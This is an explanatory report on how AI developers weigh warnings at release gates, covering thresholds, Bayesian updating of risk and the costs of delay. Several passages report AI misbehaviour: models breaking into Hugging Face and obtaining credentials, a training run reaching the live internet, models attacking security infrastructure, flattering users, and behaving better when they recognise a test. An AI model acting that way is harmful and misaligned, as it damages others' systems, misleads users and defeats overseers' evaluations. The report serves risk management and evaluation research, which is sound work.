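# How advisory warnings should enter decisions to release AI models

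## What counts as a warning, and which decisions it bears on

Companies that build large AI models decide several times whether a model is safe enough to go further: before a long training run continues, before their own staff start to work with the model, before customers get access, and in some cases before anyone can download it. Before each decision they receive warnings, such as a worrying test result, a tester's unease, an outside evaluator's advice, or an alert from software that monitors the model as it runs. Most of these warnings do not settle the decision. Since 2023 several of the largest companies have published policies on how they will respond to warnings, and researchers have borrowed ideas for such policies from aviation, nuclear power and other industries where disasters are rare.

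Suppose a company is four days from releasing a model. The model beats its predecessor on coding and mathematics, refuses dangerous requests about as often as it should, and is liked by a trial group of users. Then a team of testers reports that on long tasks the model sometimes alters files it wasn't asked to touch, then carries on as before. The team saw this in six of two hundred sessions, but can't reproduce it on demand or explain it. The test software may have a bug, or the model may have a habit that will do real damage once a million people use it. The company has to decide how the report should affect the launch.

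### The decisions, from training run to published weights

A *release decision* is a decision to allow wider use of a model. A *gate* is a point in development that a model may pass only after a stated check or approval. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) divides a model's life into three stages: research, in which staff train and test the model inside sandboxes (sealed-off computing environments); internal deployment, in which employees use it for practical work; and external deployment. OpenAI requires a safety review before a model moves from one stage to the next. For external use, *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) sets out six levels of access: fully closed, staged, hosted, cloud-based, downloadable and fully open.

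Combining these schemes gives five release decisions: whether to continue or enlarge training, allow internal use, give selected outsiders limited access, open general access, and publish the weights (the numbers that make up the trained model and allow anyone who holds them to run it). Many models never reach the last decision.

A finding can bear on one decision but not others. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's policy on severe risks, bars the release of a model with "High" capability until safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk. A model with "Critical" capability also needs safeguards during development, even if the company doesn't plan to release it. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) requires adequate safeguards against misuse before external deployment but not before internal use or further development.

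The size of the possible harm also changes from gate to gate. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, express this with a single multiplier:

$$E[H_r] = s_r \times E[H]$$

Here $E[H]$ is the expected harm that a model adds when the public can use it through an API (an interface that passes requests to a model on the company's own computers), and $s_r$ is the relative exposure under release condition $r$. Public API access has a value of 1. Access limited to trusted partners has a value below 1, and open weights can exceed 1 because people can copy the model, retrain it and remove its safety layers. The values of $s_r$ are illustrative assumptions, with less evidence behind them than any other part of the paper's model. The structure is still useful, because a warning that a company can reasonably tolerate in a trial with twenty partners may be intolerable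 for an open-weights release.

### What "no" can mean

A refusal at a gate seldom ends a project, and OpenAI's handling of its model Astra in the summer of 2026 included most of the milder forms of refusal. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company announced in August that it "cannot rule out" that Astra had reached the Critical level for hacking ability. It paused the Astra work that did not meet stricter security rules and said it would ask government agencies and independent organisations to test the model before release. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September and described stronger safeguards. Astra refused 91.5% of requests that tried to trick it into giving forbidden hacking help, against 59% for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The company also held back a large training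 run until 28 August and at first limited Astra's most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers. Fortune (2026) reported that the release slipped by some weeks, partly because of a general pause after other OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July.

So one finding led to a delay, more tests, stronger safeguards and narrower access, and the model still came out. The most extreme way to refuse a release is to cancel it. OpenAI's later decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra came close to that, although OpenAI says it makes such holds because it needs more time.

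Narrower access should be considered separately, since it can be more than a partial approval. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) models the release of a new AI system as a game between defenders and attackers. It compares a public release with an early release to defenders alone, which leaves attackers one generation behind. In that model, the value of the head start depends on how much more capable the new system is than the old one, not on its absolute capability.

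### Where warnings come from

A warning, or signal, is any information that gives decision-makers reason to think a model may cause harm beyond the next gate. Capability tests measure what a model can do. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. Because Astra might have been trained on the answers, OpenAI then built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws. During that test, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws.

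Tests of conduct measure what a model tends to do when it has the choice. In one such test, OpenAI gave models very hard hacking tasks and checked whether they would attack the surrounding security infrastructure instead of solving the task. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, tried this in 56% of the tests. Astra, the more capable model, never did, at least under test conditions. A model can therefore raise more concern than another on tests of capability but less on tests of conduct.

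Testers' impressions are harder to score. In April 2025, some of OpenAI's expert testers said that an update to GPT-4o "felt" slightly off, while the formal evaluations and a trial with users looked good. The company released the update, found that it flattered users and endorsed their worst impulses, and began to withdraw it within days. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the launch as the wrong call. The opening situation is similar, except that its testers can at least count what they saw.

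Outside evaluators give advice and have less stake in the launch than the developer. OpenAI, for example, promised to consult agencies and organisations on Astra but kept the final classification for itself.

Monitoring alerts come from software that watches a model during training or use. In September 2026 a model in training exploited a network misconfiguration to reach the live internet. The monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. Monitored use can also expose problems that no test anticipated. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built for very long tasks whose failures came to light only when employees had limited access to it. The company then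 paused that access.

Incidents elsewhere also count as signals. After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, its rival Anthropic reported evidence that its own models had breached real systems during evaluations, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) recommends that developers routinely track such outside indicators, including a rise in the use of language models for cybercrime.

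The last source of warnings is forecasts. Google sets "alert thresholds" for the capability levels it is concerned about, with a safety buffer for expected progress. A model that reaches an alert threshold may not be dangerous yet, but it may become so before the next full assessment.

### From record to automatic stop

A signal's source does not determine how it can affect a release. An *advisory signal* is a warning or indicator that decision-makers receive but have no duty to follow. An *automatic trigger* is a condition, set in advance, that leads to a specified action without a new decision. Several rules lie between these two, and the testers' report from the opening situation could fall under any of them.

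| Force of the signal | What happens to the launch |
|---|---|
| Recorded only | The report goes into a file. The launch proceeds. |
| Notified | A named person, such as the head of safety or a board member, receives the report. Nobody has to respond. |
| Mandatory review | The launch waits until someone named has examined the report. That person may then let it go ahead. |
| Presumption against release | The launch is off unless someone shows, to a stated standard, that the report is a false alarm or that safeguards cover the problem. |
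| Automatic stop | The company has fixed a limit, say unrequested file changes in 1% of sessions. Six in two hundred is 3%, so the launch stops. |

The testers cannot explain the behaviour, and four days may not be enough for anyone else to do so. If the review finds no explanation, the reviewer may still approve the launch under mandatory review, but must hold the model back under a presumption against release.

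Real procedures cover most of this range. Google's alert thresholds trigger a review rather than a stop. When a model reaches one, the company assesses how close the model is to the dangerous level. If it is far from that level and the risk is acceptable, the response may include moving the alert threshold. For alerts during training and testing, OpenAI uses a presumption in favour of pausing. Staff alerted to a likely violation of a critical security boundary must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). OpenAI's guidelines of September 2026, summarised in The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, go further and propose a priority alert that automatically pauses the affected run and summons a person. Only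 the pause is automatic, and restarting the run is a separate decision.

The same measurement can carry any of these forces. In *AGO AI Quality Gate* (2026), a release procedure for systems that answer questions from a store of documents, users assign each metric one of three modes: observe, review or block. If an answer fails a metric, the release can proceed in observe mode, goes to a human in review mode, and is stopped in block mode. A few critical findings, including leaked personal data and secrets, block the release whatever the mode.

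A warning's force can also depend on the size of the failure. *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (2026) describes a system that rejects a new version if any score falls below a critical line, for example 70% of its target, and holds it for the engineers if it narrowly misses the target. Both procedures serve ordinary software products, where a bad release does less harm than it might with a frontier model, but large developers also have to choose which failures block a release. Until the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI used its tests for hallucination and deception more to track progress than to block launches. Afterwards it committed to treating such problems as reasons to block a launch.

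Making a warning binding does not always improve release decisions. *Evaluating Enterprise Analytics Agents* (2026) recommends that domain experts calibrate a threshold against their judgements before anyone uses it to block a deployment, because a badly placed threshold will stop good releases as reliably as bad ones.

### Compute, capability and risk thresholds

Many rules of this kind depend on a limit set in advance. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) distinguishes three kinds of limit by what each measures.

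A *compute threshold* is based on the amount of calculation used to train a model. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than $10^{25}$ arithmetic operations. Compute is easy to measure and to predict before training starts, but it is a crude measure of danger. The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), a brief from an industry body, points out that a small model may have harmful abilities and a large one may have none. Both works would use compute only as a first filter for models that need a closer look.

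A *capability threshold* is a level of ability at which stated safeguards become necessary. For example, a model reaches OpenAI's Critical level for hacking if, among other things, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. Capability is a more direct indicator of harm than compute, but it doesn't account for who will have access to the model or how well society can defend itself.

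A *risk threshold* directly limits the estimated likelihood and severity of harm. American aviation rules, for example, limit the probability of a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing to one in a billion per flight hour. AI developers have no comparable accident record to estimate from, and Google DeepMind described its own estimates of harm from chemical and biological misuse of Gemini 3 Pro as "highly uncertain". Koessler and colleagues therefore propose using risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, then relying mainly on the capability thresholds to make decisions. People disagree about how binding any threshold should be.

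### What a procedure combines with the signal

Decision-makers still have to weigh a threshold or a tester's report alongside five other inputs: evidence, risk, reversibility, authority and policy. In the opening situation, the evidence includes the six sessions, the failed attempts to reproduce them, and whether the other tests could have detected the behaviour. Good scores on tests that measure something else are weak reassurance. Risk is the likelihood and severity of harm if the behaviour is real, and it depends on what the files are and how many people will give the model access to theirs.

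Reversibility is how fully, quickly and easily the company can undo the release and its effects. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) notes that a developer who first releases a hosted system to a few selected customers can update or withdraw every copy with little disruption. OpenAI needed about 24 hours to restore the earlier GPT-4o, although that did not undo the conversations people had already had. If the company publishes the model's weights, it cannot update or withdraw the copies on other people's machines.

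Authority determines whether the testers can hold the launch themselves or only ask someone else to. Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the result. Policy is what the company has promised, or is legally required, to do when it receives a report of this kind. After the GPT-4o launch, OpenAI committed to blocking launches on qualitative signals even when user trials look good. Under a promise like that, the testers' report could stop the release even if they could not yet explain the altered files.

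## How much a warning should change the estimate of risk

The company four days from launch has a report of altered files and no explanation for them. To decide how the report should affect the launch, it needs an estimate of how likely the model is to have a serious flaw, and a way to revise that estimate when a warning arrives. The calculation is short, and doctors use the same one to interpret screening tests, but finding trustworthy numbers to put into it is much harder.

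### One warning

The *base rate* is the share of comparable models that have the flaw, and it serves as the risk estimate before any test. A test's *sensitivity* is the share of flawed models it flags, and its *false-alarm rate* is the share of sound models it flags. Dividing the sensitivity by the false-alarm rate gives the *likelihood ratio*, which is how many times more likely the test is to flag a flawed model than a sound one.

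Suppose that 5% of models like this one have a serious flaw, and that a test catches 80% of flawed models and wrongly flags 10% of sound ones. Among 1,000 such models, 50 have the flaw and 950 do not. The test flags 40 of the flawed models and 95 of the sound ones. Of its 135 warnings, 40 are correct, so a warning raises the chance of a flaw from 5% to about 30%. The test passes 10 flawed models and 855 sound ones, so a pass lowers the chance to about 1.2%.

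The same calculation is quicker in odds, with $F$ for a flaw and $W$ for a warning:

$$\frac{P(F \mid W)}{P(\text{no } F \mid W)} = \frac{P(F)}{P(\text{no } F)} \times \frac{P(W \mid F)}{P(W \mid \text{no } F)}$$

A 5% chance means odds of 1 to 19. The likelihood ratio is 80% divided by 10%, or 8, so the odds after a warning are 8 to 19, which is again a probability of about 30%. Whether that is enough to delay a launch depends on the downsides of delay and the harm the flaw could do.

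The results shift a good deal with the inputs:

| Base rate | Sensitivity | False-alarm rate | Chance of a flaw after a warning | Chance of a flaw after a pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 80% | 10% | 30% | 1.2% |
| 1% | 80% | 10% | 7% | 0.2% |
| 20% | 80% | 10% | 67% | 5% |
| 5% | 80% | 1% | 81% | 1.1% |
| 5% | 80% | 30% | 12% | 1.5% |
| 5% | 40% | 10% | 17% | 3.4% |

A test's false-alarm rate largely determines how much a warning should raise the estimate of risk, but has little effect on how much a pass should lower it. The effect of a pass depends much more on sensitivity, the share of flawed models that the test flags. Decision-makers should therefore know how often the test flags sound models before they stop a launch because of a warning, and how often it misses flawed ones before they launch because of a pass.

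### Two warnings, or the same one twice

If a second test with the same error rates also flags the model, and the two tests err independently, the company can multiply the odds by 8 again. This makes them 64 to 19, or about a 77% chance of a flaw. But if the second team merely reran the first team's test on the same data, it would have got the same warning whether or not the model had a flaw. The likelihood ratio of the second warning is then 1, and the chance stays at 30%.

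Two tests are independent here only if, among sound models, a false alarm from one doesn't make a false alarm from the other more likely and, among flawed models, a correct warning from one doesn't make a correct warning from the other more likely. Many pairs of tests are only partly independent. Suppose both teams use the same automated grader, and the second team flags 60% of the sound models that the first wrongly flagged and 90% of the flawed models that the first caught. The second warning then has a likelihood ratio of only 1.5 and raises the chance of a flaw from 30% to 39%.

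The number of teams that raise a concern is a poor measure of its weight. It is more useful to check whether they relied on the same prompts, grader, test software or collection of transcripts, since a flaw in any of these could make them all wrong at once. In the opening situation, one bug in the test software could account for all six sessions with altered files, so they do not count as six separate warnings.

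The same problem arises inside a single test. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) put each of 30 questions about a trait to a model in six wordings. Answers to rewordings of one question tend to agree, so Kaplan calculates the uncertainty from the 30 questions rather than the 180 prompts. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026), which studied whether models can tell tests from real use, found a less obvious kind of dependence. Which model had written the real-use transcripts explained 11.25% of the variation in scores and could change which model scored higher. Two teams that used the same transcripts could therefore agree because the transcripts had distorted both sets of results in the same way.

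If one of two independent tests gives a warning and the other a pass, the chance of a flaw is about 9%, still above the company's initial estimate of 5%.

### Why the error rates are uncertain

To measure a test's sensitivity, a developer needs models that it knows to be flawed, and there are few confirmed failures. If a test would have caught four out of five known cases, its true sensitivity could plausibly be between 28% and 99%. With the other numbers from the example unchanged, the chance of a flaw after a warning would then be between 13% and 34%. The base rate is no easier to estimate, because a new model may be more capable than all the models used to estimate it.

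Researchers can get around the shortage by planting flaws in models. Kaplan trained two small open models, Qwen3.5-9B and Llama 3.1 8B, on 6,000 answers to medical questions and varied the share of subtly harmful answers from none to all. Kaplan then tested for side effects, such as a tendency to seek more resources or influence than a task needs. To check for false alarms, Kaplan also compared each version of a model with itself. In 40 such comparisons on the self-interest questions, the method produced two false alarms, about as many as expected by chance.

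The experiment also showed how large a change the tests could miss. When Qwen reasoned before answering, a test of 30 questions had an 80% chance of detecting a fall of about 3 percentage points in the share of good answers, with a false-alarm rate of 5%. With a set of 35 harmful requests, the smallest change that could be reliably detected was 11 to 23 points.

Even a well-measured test can miss the flaw it is meant to detect. When three quarters of the training answers were harmful, Qwen did as well on the self-interest questions as a version trained only on correct advice, but only when it reasoned first. With reasoning off, it gave the good answer 30 percentage points less often. It gave harmful answers to 2% of new medical questions with reasoning on and 42% with it off. A developer who tested the model only with reasoning on, the default setting, would have passed it. Kaplan put these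 flaws into small models on purpose, so the figures don't show how well the same tests would catch a flaw that arises by accident in a much larger model.

Tests of ability have a similar weakness, because a low score may reflect poor prompting. Li and colleagues found that questions that drew out an ability well in one model could do little better than chance in another. The software around a model can also affect its score. *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (2026) reports that the same software raised one model to the top of the scale on one measure and left another unchanged.

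### Models that recognise a test

A test also loses sensitivity if a flawed model recognizes it as a test and behaves better as a result. Li and colleagues measured recognition, using 413 transcripts of tests and 333 of real use, and tested whether 12 models could distinguish them. Given one transcript of each kind, the models rated the test as more test-like 76% to 89% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The newest model did best in each of the three commercial families. In an earlier benchmark by Needham and colleagues (2025), the highest score among nine models was 83% overall and 95% for transcripts of agents at work.

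These figures show what models can do when asked. In an ordinary test nobody asks, and a model may recognize the test without mentioning it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) examined the internal activity of six open models with 7 to 49 billion parameters. In all six, a simple classifier of that activity could separate test prompts from real ones, at least at the layer where it worked best. Each model then answered 1,000 prompts from an honesty test, three times each. For every model, at least 93.9% of the answers contained no sign that it suspected a test, and the internal signal was almost no help in predicting which answers contained such a sign.

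How often models say they suspect they are being tested varies widely. Li and colleagues cite Anthropic's 2025 report on Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the rate rose from 20% to 80% during training. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026) reports a rate below 5% in every condition for 11 of 15 models. A low rate is only mildly reassuring if models can recognise tests without mentioning it. To detect unstated suspicion, a small UK AI Security Institute project, *Measuring non verbalised eval awareness*, used models that researchers had trained to add type hints (labels for kinds of data) to Python code during evaluations. Extra type hints from these models can therefore indicate that they suspect a test, even when they don't mention it.

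Some of the evidence that models behave differently when they recognise a test comes from steering, in which researchers strengthen or weaken a pattern of activity inside a model as it runs. The talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* describes how Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned tests much less and misbehaved more when researchers weakened features associated with fake or suspicious content. This suggests that the model behaved well partly because it suspected a test. However, steering can disturb other things as well. For example, Heidari and colleagues found that strong steering made one model return empty answers.

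Recognizing a test can also make a model look less safe. *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models*, by Abdelnabi and Salem (2025), points out that models may comply with harmful requests more readily if they see no real consequences. The effect also depends on which kind of test the model suspects. In *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal*, Qwen3-32B complied 24 to 46 percentage points more often when its reasoning treated a prompt as a test of its abilities than when it treated it as a test of its limits.

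Other results point to a weaker effect. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) found only a loose connection between recognising a test and behaving differently, though it studied behaviour in depth in just one model. Kaplan found as much change on the questions that looked most like tests as on the others.

There is no general correction for these problems, but the worked example shows how much they can matter. If flawed models recognise the test half the time and then behave well, its sensitivity falls from 80% to 40%. A model that passes then has a 3.4% chance of being flawed, nearly three times the earlier figure (last row of the table). If sound models misbehave because they treat a scenario as fiction, the false-alarm rate rises instead, and a warning becomes weaker evidence of a flaw.

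More plausible tasks may make models less likely to suspect a test. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* found that suspicion depended more on whether the task was plausible than on how realistic the scenario was. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute compared its tests with records of its own staff using a coding assistant. It also ran real tasks through the test software, which helps show whether models recognize a test from the task or from the software.

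### Turning unease into a claim that someone can check

A tester's unease has no known error rates. It is much easier to use if the tester states a hypothesis, how confident they are in it, and a check that would confirm or refute it.

For the altered files, a tester might suspect that the model edits files outside its assigned folder in about 3% of long sessions. The tester is 60% confident that the model is responsible and otherwise blames the test software. Another team then runs 100 long sessions on different software. If the edits appear again, a bug in the original software can't be the whole explanation. If they don't, the chance that the model is responsible falls from 60% to about 7%, because a model that made such edits in 3% of sessions would get through 100 sessions without one only about 5% of the time.

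The check has to include enough sessions, however, because six cases in two hundred are also compatible with a true rate near 1%. At that rate, 100 clean sessions would still leave a 35% chance that the model is responsible. Several hundred sessions would be a better test, if the company can run them in four days.

Testers can treat vaguer impressions the same way. Those who felt that the GPT-4o update was slightly off could have proposed that the new version endorsed users' mistaken beliefs more often than the old one. A blind comparison of the two versions on the same prompts would have tested that. If testers write down beforehand which result would count against their hypothesis, nobody can easily reinterpret the outcome as the launch gets closer. Over time, the records also give the company something like an error rate, because it can check whether hunches its testers held with 60% confidence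 proved right about 60% of the time.

### Missing and failed tests

When a test crashes, runs out of time, or never starts, the estimate should normally stay where it was, which is 5% in the worked example. A company that records the missing test as a pass will put the risk at 1.2%, understating it by a factor of four. If it treats the missing test as a warning, it will overstate the risk sixfold. The record therefore needs a separate entry for "no result". Kaplan reported the cases where Qwen reached its output limit without giving an answer separately from the good and bad answers.

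Heidari and colleagues mention an outside evaluator that declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model often voiced suspicion that it was being tested, which would have made the results unreliable. The evaluator's decision gave the developer a reason to doubt passes on similar tests, but it was not evidence either way about the model's alignment.

The cause of a gap in the test results can itself be evidence. If flawed models cause a test to crash more often than sound ones do, a crash has its own likelihood ratio, but someone has to establish that difference first. A test can also finish and reveal very little. If a set of requests can't reliably detect a change smaller than 11 points, finding no change offers little reassurance that there wasn't a change of 5. A company that records the result only as a pass will soon forget this limit. When a test finds no change, Kaplan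 therefore reports how large a change it could have missed.

### Combining signals in a Bayesian network

Two warnings can be worked through by hand, but a real decision may involve a dozen test scores along with threat reports and expert opinions, many of which depend on one another. For cyber risk, *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) proposes a *Bayesian network*, a diagram of variables in which arrows show how each one affects the probabilities of others.

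Each variable, or node, has a set of possible states whose probabilities add up to one. For example, a node for the quality of AI-written attack code might have "expert-level" as one state. A node with no incoming arrows has a starting probability for each state. Every other node has a set of probabilities for each combination of states that the nodes feeding into it can take. When new evidence changes one node, the software recalculates the rest.

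The white paper illustrates this with phishing, in which attackers send deceptive messages to obtain passwords or money. Its small network ends in a node for whether an employee opens a malicious email. The probability of that depends on nodes for the attack, such as an AI model's command of language, and nodes for defences, such as email filters. A network can also represent dependence between warnings. If two tests share a grader, whoever builds the network has to notice this and make both results depend on a node for the grader's reliability. The second warning then adds less to the estimate of risk.

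The numbers come from tests of AI models, historical records, academic studies, threat reports and experts. For phishing, the evidence includes an experiment in which an automated system persuaded 54% of recipients to click, compared with 12% for traditional messages. But Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that no standard method exists for converting a test result into a probability, and where data are scarce, experts have to supply the figures.

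Their proposal weights each expert's guess by the expert's confidence, as if the guess were a set of observations. If an expert expects 30% of people to click and claims the confidence that 20 observations would justify, the guess counts as 6 clicks in 20. If a trial of 100 messages then produces 54 clicks, the combined estimate is 60 in 120, or 50%. Had the expert claimed the confidence of 200 observations, the estimate would be 114 in 300, or 38%. The 12-point difference comes entirely from the expert's stated confidence. Without a trial, the estimate would be the expert's guess.

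Errors can also compound when an estimate combines the probabilities of several stages. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Barrett, Murray and colleagues (2025) ask experts how likely an attacker is to succeed at one stage of an attack, given the result of the previous stage. If an attack has five stages and the true chance of success at each is 60%, the whole attack succeeds about 8% of the time. Experts who estimated 80% for each stage would put the chance of the whole attack succeeding at about 33%.

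Nobody can yet check such a network against a record of intolerable outcomes. Jackson and colleagues suggest testing whether a network would have predicted later incidents from earlier data, and they warn that industry reports may exaggerate threats to increase demand for security products. They present the phishing network as an illustration and don't use it to rate an actual model. For now, a network is probably most useful for showing how much the result changes when each guess is varied within a plausible range. A developer can keep a guess that barely changes the result, but should try to replace it with a measurement before the launch if varying it moves the chance of a successful attack from 8% to 33%.

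## When a weak warning justifies delay: cost, reversibility and time

In the worked example, the chance of a serious flaw after one warning was about 30%. Although the model was probably sound, the company might still be right to delay its release, depending on what would be lost by waiting and how much harm the delay would prevent. If the harm would be large and permanent, even a very small chance of a flaw can justify waiting.

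### The basic rule

Let $p$ be the chance that the model has the flaw, $C$ the cost of holding the release, and $L$ the harm that holding avoids if the flaw is real. If the company launches now, its expected loss is $p \times L$. If it holds, it pays $C$ whether or not the flaw exists. It should therefore hold when

$$p \times L > C, \quad \text{that is, when} \quad p > \frac{C}{L}$$

The rule assumes that the company uses the delay to find and fix the flaw. If it launches the same model a month later, it has incurred $C$ and still faces the harm. If the work has only a chance $f$ of fixing the flaw, delaying avoids a loss of $f \times L$ on average, and the threshold for delay rises to $C/(fL)$.

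Suppose that holding a release costs the company 1 unit, and that it measures harm in the same unit. A serious flaw would do 100 units of harm if the company published the weights, because nobody can recall the copies. It would do 10 in a hosted model, which the company can roll back once it notices the problem. The bar for holding is then a 1% chance of a serious flaw for published weights and a 10% chance for the hosted model. The estimates of that chance in the worked example are 1.2% after a pass, 5% before any test and 30% after a warning.

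| Chance of a flaw | Expected harm, published weights | Decision | Expected harm, hosted model | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2% | 1.2 | Hold | 0.12 | Launch |
| 5% | 5 | Hold | 0.5 | Launch |
| 30% | 30 | Hold | 3 | Hold |

The warning changes the decision only for the hosted model. The company should withhold the weights even if the model passes the test, because the test misses a fifth of flawed models and a pass still leaves a 1.2% chance of a flaw, above the 1% threshold for delay. A second, independent pass would lower that chance to about 0.3%, which is low enough to publish. The decision after one pass is close, though. If the delay had only an 80% chance of fixing the flaw, the threshold would be 1.25% and the company should publish.

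All these numbers are invented, and in practice $L$ is usually the hardest to estimate. When the harm is uncertain, the company should use the average harm rather than the most likely harm. If publishing a flawed model would probably do harm of 30 but had a one in ten chance of doing harm of 1,000, the average would be 127 and the bar would be 0.8%. Using only the most likely harm, 30, would put the bar at 3.3%.

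The bar for delay also depends on whose losses the company counts. The company bears much of the loss from a delay, but outsiders may bear most of the harm from a bad release. If the company counted only a tenth of the harm from published weights, it would set the bar at 10%, the same bar it would use if it could recall them.

The cost of holding includes lost revenue and whatever users, researchers and the public lose by waiting. It depends on which work stops. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that stricter security for the company's research systems caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". Many research jobs stayed paused until engineers could move them to safer systems, and OpenAI moved safety and alignment work first. That order makes sense under the rule, because stopping the search for the flaw adds to $C$ without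 making the model safer.

### What another test is worth

A company can often run another test before it decides. That test is worth at most the amount by which a perfect version of it would reduce the expected loss.

Suppose the hosted model has a 30% chance of having the flaw. Without more information, the company should hold the release and lose 1, since launching has an expected harm of 3. If a test could show immediately and without error whether the flaw exists, the company would hold and lose 1 in the 30% of cases where the test found the flaw, and would launch and lose nothing in the other 70%. Its expected loss would fall from 1 to 0.3, so the test is worth at most about 0.7. If running the test would cause a larger loss than that, the company should skip it and proceed with the repair.

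At 5%, the same perfect test is worth 0.45, because it would cut the expected loss from 0.5 to 0.05. Its value is highest, at 0.9, when the estimate is 10%, exactly at the bar. There is therefore good reason to run another test when the estimate is near the bar, and less reason the further away it is.

Real tests are worth less, sometimes much less. Suppose the company runs a second, independent test with the same error rates as the first. Another warning would raise the chance of a flaw from 30% to 77%, and the company would hold the model, while a pass would lower the chance to about 9%, and the company would launch. With this test, the expected loss is about 0.9, two thirds of it from flawed models that the test misses, so the test reduces the expected loss by only about 0.1.

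For published weights, the second test can't help with the launch decision at this point, because no result would change it. Even after a pass, the chance of a flaw would be 9%, far above the 1% bar, so the company would delay the release either way. The test might still help engineers find the cause.

The testers in the opening situation can use this to choose how many sessions to run. If the habit of altering files counts as a serious flaw, the 7% chance that remains after 100 clean sessions is low enough to launch a hosted model but not to publish weights. To get that chance below 1%, they would need about 165 clean sessions if the model alters files in 3% of sessions, or about 500 if it does so in 1%.

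### Irreversible choices

In 1974, Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* and Claude Henry's *Investment Decisions Under Uncertainty* explained why irreversible choices need special treatment. Arrow and Fisher considered whether to develop a natural area that nobody could later restore. If better information about the costs and benefits will arrive, waiting has extra value because it leaves the decision-maker free to act on that information. Economists call this *option value*. It exists even for someone who cares only about the average outcome, not the risk.

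Suppose publishing a model's weights brings a benefit of 8, and there is a 5% chance of a flaw that would do harm of 100. Publishing now is worth 3 on average, which is better than never publishing. But if the company can wait and learn for certain whether the flaw exists, it can publish only if the model is sound. If waiting loses 1 in value either way, it is worth 95% of 8, minus 1, or 6.6, so a company that considered only publishing now or never publishing would miss the best option.

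With a hosted model and a harm of 10, launching at once is worth 7.5, which is more than waiting is worth, because the company can still act on bad news after launch.

The $C/L$ rule already includes this option value, because it compares launching now with a delay in which the company learns something and acts on it. A company that lowered the threshold for delay further because the release was irreversible would count that value twice.

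Arrow, Fisher and Henry's result depends on useful information arriving during the wait. A company that holds a model for a month without testing it bears the costs of the delay and ends with the same estimate as before. Some information may come only from use, since customers bring tasks that testers didn't think of.

Delay can also do lasting harm. If a model could find flaws in hospital software before criminals do, releasing it late might leave hospitals open to attacks that do irreversible damage. The benefits people miss during the delay also count, even if the company can provide them later. If the total harm from waiting were 6 rather than 1, a company should withhold the weights only if the chance of a flaw were above 6%, so at 5% it should publish. Irreversibility favours waiting only to the extent that the harm from a bad release is harder to undo than the harm from a late one.

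### Withdrawing a model and undoing its effects

A developer can usually cut off access to a hosted model, but this does not undo what the model or its users have already done. The harm of 10 in the example includes all harm that occurs before the company withdraws the model, plus any damage that remains afterwards. If the remaining damage is large, the warning needed to justify delaying a hosted release may be only slightly stronger than the one needed to justify delaying the publication of weights.

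Shutting down a model does not undo a data theft. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 obtained credentials for its platform, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI*, a Spanish-language trade press report. Shutting down the agents stops them from using the credentials, but anyone else with a copy can use them until the owner cancels them. If the agents had copied private files, nobody could have been sure of deleting every copy. Similarly, a company may intend to offer a model only as a hosted service, but if someone steals the weights, the company can no longer withdraw the model from everyone who has it.

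Users' reliance on a model is less dramatic and can build up for months. A business may rebuild its customer service around the model and let go of the staff who did that work. If the developer then withdraws the model, access ends within minutes, but the business can't restore its old service as quickly. Withdrawal may itself do harm, which makes the developer more reluctant to withdraw the model.

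A company that calls a release reversible should therefore know how soon it would notice a problem, how quickly it could cut off access, and what damage would remain. A quick rollback does little to reduce $L$ if the flaw goes unnoticed for a year.

### Releasing in stages

In a staged release, the developer widens access in steps and decides after each one whether to continue. Early stages limit how many people a flaw can harm, and the developer can still withdraw the model. The developer gives up some benefits for a while but can learn from real use before making a choice it can't undo.

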